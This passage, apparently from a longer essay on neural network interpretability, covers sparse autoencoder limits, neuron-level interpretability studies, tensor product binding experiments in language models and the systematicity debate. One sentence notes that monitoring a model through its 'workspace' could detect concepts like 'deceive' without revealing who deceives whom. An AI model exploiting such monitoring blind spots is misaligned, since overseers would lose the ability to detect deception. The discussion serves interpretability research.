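Larger dictionaries can also make the general entries less reliable. Suppose a model represents "bridge" and "Golden Gate" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and adds them for a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge. Using both entries incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using a single entry that points along their sum incurs a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty therefore favors an autoencoder that includes "bridge" in the specific entry and leaves the general one inactive. Someone who relied on the general entry to detect bridges would then miss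 the Golden Gate Bridge. This effect is called absorption, and Arora and colleagues list it and feature splitting among the reasons to avoid learned dictionaries.

Another reason is that the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage from replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version. The model then usually predicted the next word only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often made this loss look small by reporting it on a linear scale.

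Readable features may not reflect anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that commonly used average scores are often too crude to show whether an autoencoder has captured learned computation. This may be because text already has a sparse structure, which a network with random weights preserves. Still, some features of trained models clearly do come from learning.

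Sparse autoencoders also do poorly against simpler methods. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform them, and *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that they score below simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models with them. But an ordinary probe finds only concepts that someone has thought to label, so autoencoders can still be useful for finding concepts nobody was looking for.

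### Readable neurons versus one neuron per concept

In 2026, several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Their results concern whether people can understand what each neuron does and whether each concept has its own neuron, two questions that are easy to confuse.

A person may be able to understand a layer's units even if some concepts have no unit of their own. In Hinton's family-tree network, a person could understand units such as the one for nationality, but no unit in the same layer stood for Colin, one of the people in the tree. A concept can also have its own neuron even if that neuron is ambiguous. This would be true of cat faces if the cat-and-car neuron were the only one that responded to them.

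### Can people understand each neuron?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, had helped find that evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah traced a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car as a combination of these neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

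Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the retrained network's last layer were. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, each neuron in a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. Instead, across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

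For most of the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would think its responses were unrelated.

Cammarata's figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is a product,

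$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that acts as a gate. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can add either its vector $w$ or the opposite, and Cammarata counts these two cases separately. About 90% had one main job, around 7% had two related ones and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

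Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how weak an activation still counts and on what counts as one job. A sceptic could say that "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only through the neuron's history, and that calling them one job comes close to redefining polysemanticity. The experiment on network size is stronger evidence because it compares what the two explanations predict, but it used image networks. It also does not contradict the mathematics of the toy model, so superposition remains possible. The dispute is about how much of it real networks have.

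A more detailed study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examined one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and grouped each neuron's activations by which other parts of the network caused and used them. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare second use for tornadoes.

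AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions. One describes a neuron that responds to the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about inequality of wealth. Tigges and colleagues tested whether such descriptions are good enough to predict what a neuron does:

- A second model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
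- Simulating a neuron's strong activations word by word repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- The descriptions were also good enough to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Random text is an easy comparison because a passage about the richest 1% looks nothing like most of the internet. A harder test would include text about milk with 1% fat. The simulation also covers only strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies can check whether the findings apply to models with unpublished designs.

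The choice of model may matter too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in Goodfire's study, is a mixture-of-experts model. Its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) studied two other models of this type and found that much of their neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router's sorting. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. That check did not include Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose routing depends much less on the token's identity.

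*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone. But the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely as the next word. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

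One study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In the same study, neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

Shone and Dunlap read these outputs with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in one layer affects the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that very noisy estimates at some positions distort this average, and they introduce an improved version of the lens. The 1% figure therefore depends on the lens as well as on the sampled cases. It also measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron with several unrelated triggers can still have one consistent output.

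### Does each concept have its own neuron?

The "John" neuron is readable, but it does not contain the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel. It also adds the word "John" for the password tool, so other neurons must distinguish the tool from the Gospel writer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable even though it was spread out.

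Removing a single neuron may not change a model's answer, because other neurons can support the same answer. Suppose five neurons each add 1 to the score for "John", which leads "Luke" by 3.5. The answer changes only after four of the five are turned off. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found similar redundancy among the layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. They searched for the smallest set of layers a model needs to work out a fact about a person or thing, and found that these sets often skip layers.

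Grammar also involves many neurons, though a small share of the total. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and set all others to their average activations. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of a set of neurons $C$ is

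$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the averaged one by 0 and the selected neurons by 3.8, the score is 0.95.

For subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, roughly as few units as with a sparse autoencoder. The model has about 460,000 MLP neurons at every word position, and the same neuron at two positions counts as two of the 200. This result undermines the view that neurons are too tangled to interpret, but 200 is still far more than one neuron per concept.

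Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons matter at each token. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. The 7.8% excludes one expert that the model always uses. By inneratom-ai's count, including this expert raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9%:

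| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons in total, but a smaller share of the neurons they have. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger. These numbers cover everything the model does at a token, including grammar, topic and guesses about the next word, so they don't show how many neurons represent any one concept or whether those neurons are readable.

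Researchers can measure how widely a concept is spread across neurons by limiting how many neurons a probe may use. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, training probes that could read only $k$ neurons and varying $k$. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with hundreds, that neuron carries nearly all the information about the concept that a linear probe can find. They found neurons in middle layers that seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context, while early layers used combinations of neurons. Whether a single neuron stands for a concept therefore depends on the concept and the layer.

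Harmfulness is more abstract than a name or a verb ending, and representing it seems to take more than one neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine weak evidence from many neurons, which helps if no single neuron represents every form of harm. For steering the model, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

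## How a pattern keeps track of who did what to whom

A list of the concepts active in a network does not show who did what to whom, whether each concept has its own neuron or is spread over many. This is the binding problem mentioned earlier. "Anna hands Ben the key" and "Ben hands Anna the key" contain the same people, object and act, so adding up the concept vectors gives the same result for both. If Anna is (1, 0) and Ben is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) whoever hands over the key.

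A network could instead have a separate direction for every combination of noun and role, such as Anna-as-giver and Anna-as-receiver. But 10,000 nouns and 100 roles would require a million directions, and what the network learned about Anna as a giver would not automatically apply to her as a receiver. The symbolic expression give(Anna, Ben, key) avoids both problems because "Anna" is the same symbol in every slot.

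### Binding by multiplication

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, in which each role has its own vector. Whatever occupies a role is called its filler. We bind a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a matrix called the outer product. We then add up the matrices for all the role-filler pairs.

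Let the giver role be (1, 0) and the receiver role (1, 1). When Anna gives and Ben receives, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and when Ben gives and Anna receives, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

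The two events now have different representations, although each uses the same four vectors.

To find out who gives, we multiply the matrix by (1, −1), a step called unbinding. The first matrix yields (1, 0), which is Anna, and the second yields (0, 1), which is Ben. This works because (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the giver role and 0 with the receiver role. Multiplying by the giver role itself would not work, because the two roles overlap. The first matrix would then yield (1, 1), a mixture of Anna and Ben.

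In the general form that Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use, a set of fillers $f_i$ with roles $r_i$ becomes

$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}, \qquad T u_j = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j$$

where the unbinding vector $u_j$ has a dot product of 1 with role $j$ and 0 with every other role. Such vectors exist if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. Unbinding is then exact. The fillers don't have to meet this condition, so similar people or objects can have similar vectors.

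Suppose we add a third role, the object handed over, and give it the vector (0, 1). The receiver role is now the sum of the other two, so no vector isolates the giver. Multiplying by (1, −1) returns Anna's vector minus the key's. A network may still identify Anna as the nearest known filler, and McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can be highly accurate in practice even when the role vectors are not linearly independent.

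A symbolic rule such as "whoever receives the key has it" becomes one calculation, $T u_{\text{receiver}}\, r_{\text{holder}}^{\top}$. It retrieves the receiver, whoever that is, and binds them to the role of holder.

The drawback is size, because binding a filler with $d_f$ entries to a role with $d_r$ entries produces $d_f \times d_r$ entries. Exact unbinding requires $d_r$ to be at least the number of roles, so with 50 roles of 50 entries each, fillers of 1,000 entries produce a pattern of 50,000. In "Clara saw Anna hand Ben the key", the handing of the key fills a role in the event of Clara seeing it. Binding the pattern for the handing to that role multiplies its size by 50 again, to 2.5 million entries.

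### Holographic representations

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from 1991, avoid this growth. They bind two vectors of length $n$ by circular convolution:

$$(f \circledast r)_k = \sum_{j} f_j\, r_{(k-j) \bmod n}$$

The result also has $n$ entries, however deeply the events are nested. The calculation adds up the entries of the outer product along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges, so it loses information. Unbinding returns the filler plus noise, which grows with the number of bound pairs, so a further step has to find the closest known filler. With ten bound pairs of random vectors, each with 1,000 entries and length 1, the right filler scores about 1 in this comparison, while wrong ones score about √(10/1,000) = 0.1 above or below zero.

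Adding entries along diagonals is a linear operation, so a holographic representation is a tensor product followed by a linear transformation. According to McCoy and colleagues, the same is true of all the major schemes of this kind.

### Binding identifiers in language models

Transformers keep a separate vector for each word, so they don't have to pack an event into one vector. But they still need to mark which words belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave a model texts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in.

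They proposed that the model adds the same kind of label, a binding identifier, to both members of a pair. For a person $e$ and a country $a$ in pair number $k$, the activations are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches Bob's. Plain addition is enough because each sum stays at its own position in the text.

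If this is right, swapping the identifiers should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second identifiers by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to one item's activations and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still answered according to the original text.

| Identifiers swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
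|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both restores the original pairs, so the answers return to normal. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. When the researchers moved the two people past each other in the model's position information, its answers hardly changed, so the identifiers don't simply encode a word's position.

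Identifiers from one task often worked in another. In texts with three pairs, where guessing would score 33%, the model scored 88% with identifiers from the same task, 80% with identifiers from a task about fruit and 47% with identifiers from short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but they also found a question-answering task where the model bound items differently.

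These experiments used only a few pairs. In longer lists, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three ways of retrieving the answer. Take a prompt that lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, then asks what Tim loves. A second prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the first. The new answer depends on what this activation contains:

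- "Jam" if it records that the question concerns the second pair.
- "Ale" if it records that the question concerns Ann.
- "Pie" if it points directly to the answer.

In lists of 20 groups with three items each, a group's place in the list controlled the model's answer for groups near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour for groups in the middle. There, the model relied more on the other two. A formula combining all three had 95% agreement with the model's predictions.

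A binding identifier shows that items belong together, but not what role each one has. Anna, Ben and the key all belong to the same event, so the model must also represent their roles. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a code with both parts, in which models bind an attribute to an entity number and a relation number. Linear probes can read both numbers, and editing them changes the model's answers.

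Sometimes one position has to hold several bindings. If Alice prepares food and Bob eats it, the vector at "food" may have to represent both facts. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models store information about several entities at one position, but can't always use it in later computations. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) points out that some networks produce only one vector for their entire input, so matching identifiers across positions can't explain how they bind concepts.

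### Fitting a tensor product to a network

In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues published a test of whether ordinary networks learn tensor product representations without anyone building them in. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a network's encoding $E$ of its input with

$$E^{\text{TPR}} = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix that changes the size and coordinates of the tensor product, and $b$ is a fixed vector. McCoy and others had introduced the method for recurrent networks in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018).

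The simplest case in the new study is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list such as Q M Z into a vector of 64 numbers. Its second half, the decoder, must then produce Z M Q from that vector. All ten copies of the network reversed every test list, so the vector must contain both the letters and their order.

McCoy and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and trained the filler vectors, role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring $E^{\text{TPR}}$ as close as possible to $E$. Each filler and role vector had 20 entries, so $W$ had to compress 400 numbers into 64. They then gave $E^{\text{TPR}}$ to the network's decoder and counted how often it reversed the whole list correctly.

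The researcher has to decide what the roles are. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left did badly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to adding up the letters, also failed. Roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than positions counted from both ends, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 position roles, so having more adjustable numbers does not by itself explain the good fit.

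Two-ended positions also worked for three other kinds of network and for two more tasks, copying a list and outputting its letters alternately from the start and end. Average accuracy was at least 97.3% for every combination of network and task. When networks only had to sort the letters alphabetically, which made input order irrelevant, adding up the letters gave a reasonable approximation. Networks therefore seem to use bindings mainly when the task requires them.

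### Seven language models

Language models have no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues studied the activations at the full stop, the first position where attention can draw on the whole sentence. The models were Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector, then gave this network the tensor product version of that vector instead.

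With subject, verb and object as roles, the reconstructions were perfect for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". For lists of three to five nouns, they worked about as well as the real vectors. In more complicated sentences, word positions counted from both ends of the sentence fitted better than grammatical roles, even when the separate network had to output the sentence's grammatical structure. The full stop's vector therefore seems to store word order more than grammar.

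For complicated sentences, the tensor-product approximations often worked better than the real vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the tensor products. McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors contain a noisy tensor product, which the equation reproduces without the noise.

The equation may still miss a good deal of what is in the vector. Zhang and McCoy fitted the same kind of equation to three language models' vectors for full stops and reported an $R^2$ "over 0.60" for all three models, so it may leave as much as 40% of the variation unexplained. Models designed to summarise a text in one vector reached over 0.90. Reconstructing a short sentence requires only its words and their order, so it can succeed even if the equation misses other information.

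Zhang and McCoy also showed that tensor products would explain why vector analogies work. Replacing Anna with Clara as the giver adds the same vector, $W((f_{\text{Clara}} - f_{\text{Anna}}) \otimes r_{\text{giver}})$, whatever else the sentence contains. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) likewise suggest in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that linear directions may reflect an underlying tensor product structure.

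### Replacing the prompt inside GPT-OSS

Those results do not show that the language models themselves use this structure, because a newly trained network reconstructed the sentences. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced the activations inside GPT-OSS-20b and let it answer as usual. They replaced every vector in the part of the prompt that varied between questions, in all 25 layers. This took more than 3,000 hours of GPU time, so they tested only one language model this way.

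| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Evaluate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 | above 96% |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% |
| Computer code | Predict the output of a short Python program | above 96% |
| Language | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | 94% |
| Language | Change the past tense to the present | above 96% |
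| Language | Turn a statement into a yes-or-no question | above 96% |

With the best roles, average accuracy stayed close to normal in all six tasks. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

In this version, the vector at each position contains that position's word and all the words before it. A word's role depends on its place in the sentence and on the position where the model stores it. For instance, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" includes "spy" with the role "subject noun, stored at the object noun". Versions where each vector contained only its own position's word did worse.

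The number of roles ranged from 185 in arithmetic to 3,771 in code, but each role vector had only 50 entries. At most 50 such vectors can be linearly independent, so exact unbinding is impossible for the full set. In the small example with Anna and Ben, by contrast, we could recover each person perfectly.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If GPT-OSS uses these bindings, changing one of them should change its answer accordingly. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the adjective belongs to the subject. To move it to the object, McCoy and colleagues calculated

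$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}})$$

at every layer and position that should contain the word, with the role adjusted for each position. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

Each kind of edit was tested on 100 examples. In the tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89% of the time. Moving a relative clause worked 96% of the time, even though the verb in the clause sometimes had to change from singular to plural. Across the six tasks, the 31 kinds of edit worked 90.3% of the time on average.

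Editing only the word's own position worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but much less well for moving a word to another role. The model therefore seems to spread information about structure over several positions.

The edits might have changed only word order, not grammatical roles. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" with "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but gives it a different grammatical role in each. For this pair of sentence types, each edit always worked on the type it was designed for and never on the other. For some relative clauses, the wrong edit also worked in 39% of cases for one sentence type and 61% for the other.

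### Pairings that the equation has not seen

The equation can fit a network even if the network has no systematic way of combining fillers with roles. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an artificial network that had an unrelated random vector for each filler-role pair, so that Anna-as-giver had nothing in common with Anna-as-receiver. DISCOVER still approximated the network well.

Researchers can test whether a network combines fillers and roles systematically or gives every pair an unrelated vector by leaving some pairs out while fitting the equation. For example, if "scientist" appears in the fitting data but never as a subject, the equation can predict the network's vector for "scientist" as a subject if the network is systematic, but not if the vectors are unrelated. In that case, with $n$ unseen pairs, the best possible strategy is to place the $n$ leftover words at random, which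 gets them all right $1/n!$ of the time.

The artificial network failed this test, while almost all the trained networks did better than guessing. Exceptions included the standard transformer trained to alternate letters from the two ends of a list, the first layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS's arithmetic. On data used to choose the settings, accuracy for GPT-OSS's arithmetic with two unseen pairs was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with at least 94% in the other five tasks.

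Many of the successes also depended on a penalty that discouraged the equation from using more dimensions than it needed. In three language models, accuracy on unseen pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. Needing the penalty doesn't invalidate the result, because the artificial network shows that an equation with enough dimensions can memorise each pair separately. But it means that a failure could come from the fitting procedure rather than the network.

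Even the successful results describe only the form of the network's vectors. McCoy and colleagues left the pairs out when fitting the equation, not when training the network, so the test does not show that a network can handle combinations that were absent from its training data.

### How much the DISCOVER results prove

The edits and the unseen pairs are stronger evidence than the close approximations, because both tests could have failed even if the fit was good. Together, they make it likely that GPT-OSS uses role–filler bindings in at least five of the six tasks, but they do not show that all its processing works this way.

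A short conventional program could solve every task, and McCoy and colleagues chose roles that contain the information such a program would need. The replacement can therefore leave out tone, plausibility or a speaker's likely purpose without lowering the score. It also changes only the model's representation of the prompt, so GPT-OSS still used its ordinary attention and MLPs to work out the answer. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model computes outer products to build its vectors.

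A set of roles that fits a network well may also contain information that the network doesn't encode. For example, if a network only counted positions from the left, roles that count from both ends would still fit it perfectly. Because holographic representations and similar schemes are tensor products followed by a linear transformation, DISCOVER can't distinguish which of them a network uses. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbolic structures without fully implementing them.

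Binding is also unreliable in models that process images. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) notes that these models bind features to objects markedly worse than the brain does, especially in cluttered scenes or when objects share features.

### Bindings that a list of words misses

A network can also represent roles in a form that some tools for reading it can't detect. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models using sentences about which of two people, such as a doctor and a lawyer, treated the other. It compared the full residual stream with the "workspace", a small part of the stream that tools such as the J-lens can translate into words.

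Linear probes on the full stream identified who did the treating almost perfectly. Linear probes on the workspace did worse than those on a random part of the stream the same size as the workspace. More complex probes tested whether the linear ones were too weak.

Dawlah and colleagues also steered the models along a direction for one person's role. In two of the three models, this changed which person the model said did the treating. But it had no more effect than control edits on how strongly the answer depended on the person's actual role in the sentence. Removing the most active workspace directions damaged binding in only one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. This was both the largest Gemma model and the one trained to follow instructions, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

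Someone who monitors a model through the workspace could therefore see the concepts "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" without learning whether the model plans to deceive the user or the reverse.

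## What symbols offer that activation patterns may lack

A symbolic program can swap Anna and Ben in give(Anna, Ben, key) without learning anything new. Tests of tensor products in GPT-OSS suggest that networks can also bind people to roles, but nothing in a network's design forces it to do so. In the 1980s, when many researchers hoped neural networks would explain the mind, this difference became the basis of the best-known argument against them.

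### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where connectionism is the view that networks of simple units explain how minds work. They began by observing that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book lacks it, because he can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

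The argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic, just as language is.
2. The best explanation is that related thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. Networks have no such parts. The only basic relation between their units is that one activates or inhibits another.
4. Someone could build a network that does have them, but it would then be implementing a symbol system, much as the circuits of a laptop implement a program.

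A network therefore either fails to explain systematicity or explains it only by running symbols underneath.

The second step relies on a strict notion of a part. In a symbolic program, the expression "A & B" literally contains the expression "A", and a rule that turns "P & Q" into "P" works on any expression of that form, however long. A simple network might have one unit labelled "A & B" that activates another labelled "A". The labels help the researcher, but the network would run the same way without them. The network could get from "A & B" to "A" and still be unable to get from "C & D" to "C". Using many units to represent each expression doesn't help, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, because a pattern can be spread over many units and still have no parts that mean anything.

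According to an older argument, people can understand indefinitely many sentences, which a finite system can only do by building them from parts. Connectionists could deny that people have this ability, and David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity is harder to deny because it only concerns short sentences that everyone understands.

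### Parts that are not separate tokens

Paul Smolensky, who proposed tensor product representations, rejected the third step. In a tensor product, no role-filler pair has units of its own, yet each pair contributes to the pattern for the whole event and affects what happens next. He concluded that constituents can be real without being separate tokens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* turns this into a general distinction between two styles of compositionality. In the concatenative style, which is essential to symbolic systems, a whole contains its parts, as the sentence "Anna hands Ben the key" contains the word "Anna". In the functional style, which is typical of networks, there only has to be a reliable way to build the whole from its parts and get the parts back from it.

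Arithmetic provides a simple example. Let Anna be 1 and Ben be 3, and encode who gives to whom as

$$2^{\text{giver}} \times 3^{\text{receiver}}$$

Suppose Anna is numbered 1 and Ben 3, and an act of giving is encoded with the giver's number as the exponent of 2 and the recipient's as the exponent of 3. Anna giving to Ben is then 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and Ben giving to Anna is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. The digits 1 and 3 don't appear in 54, but factorising it recovers both people and their roles.

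Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 with two objections. The first was that parts which aren't actually present can't cause anything, so a process can't respond to them. In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), Chalmers answered this with an experiment. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into 13 numbers. A second network learned to turn the numbers for an active sentence into those for its passive counterpart. After training on 75 pairs, it converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly. It never unpacked a sentence into words, which a conventional program would have to do.

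The experiment was small, with five possible words for each slot. The first network had been trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test, so the test sentences were new only to the conversion step. Chalmers accepted that people don't need to see more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. He offered the result as proof that such processing is possible, not as a model of learning.

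Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection was that human thought is always systematic, so a theory has to explain why it must be, not just show that a network can be. A network could be able to represent John loving the girl whenever it can represent the girl loving John, but another network's abilities could come in arbitrary pairs. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. The relevant question is whether a system becomes systematic under the conditions in which it normally develops, and Chalmers conceded that connectionists had no account of that yet. The objection also applies to symbols, because a programmer can write a grammar in which Anna can only be the giver.

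Chalmers also noticed that the original argument rules out too much. Researchers agree that a network can implement a Turing machine, an idealised computer that manipulates symbols. If no network could have meaningful parts, this one couldn't either. The third step must therefore fail for some networks, and the argument doesn't explain why it should fail only for those that implement symbol systems.

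Fodor still rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), but by then both sides accepted that networks could have structured representations of some kind. Chater and Oaksford had already concluded in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that structure could not be the main point of disagreement, given the many attempts to build such representations.

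### Does training make networks systematic?

Chalmers's reply makes a philosophical dispute testable, since researchers can train a network with some combinations left out and see whether it can handle them. The early results were poor. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that the standard networks of the time could not show strong systematicity, which roughly means using a word correctly in a position where it never appeared during training. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it unclear whether any model proposed by then had met the challenge.

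The best-known later test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018 in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network reads a command such as "walk twice" and has to output the actions, such as WALK WALK. When Lake and Baroni held out random commands, recurrent networks got more than 99% of them right. In a harder version, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, while other verbs appeared in all kinds of commands. Anyone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice", but the networks got only about 1% of such commands right.

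In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that a different kind of training largely fixed this. They trained a transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each of which gave words new, invented meanings. Memorising the meanings from one puzzle didn't help with the next, so the network had to work them out from a few examples and use the words in new combinations. It then got more than 99% of the "jump" commands right, but still failed when a command required a longer output than any in training.

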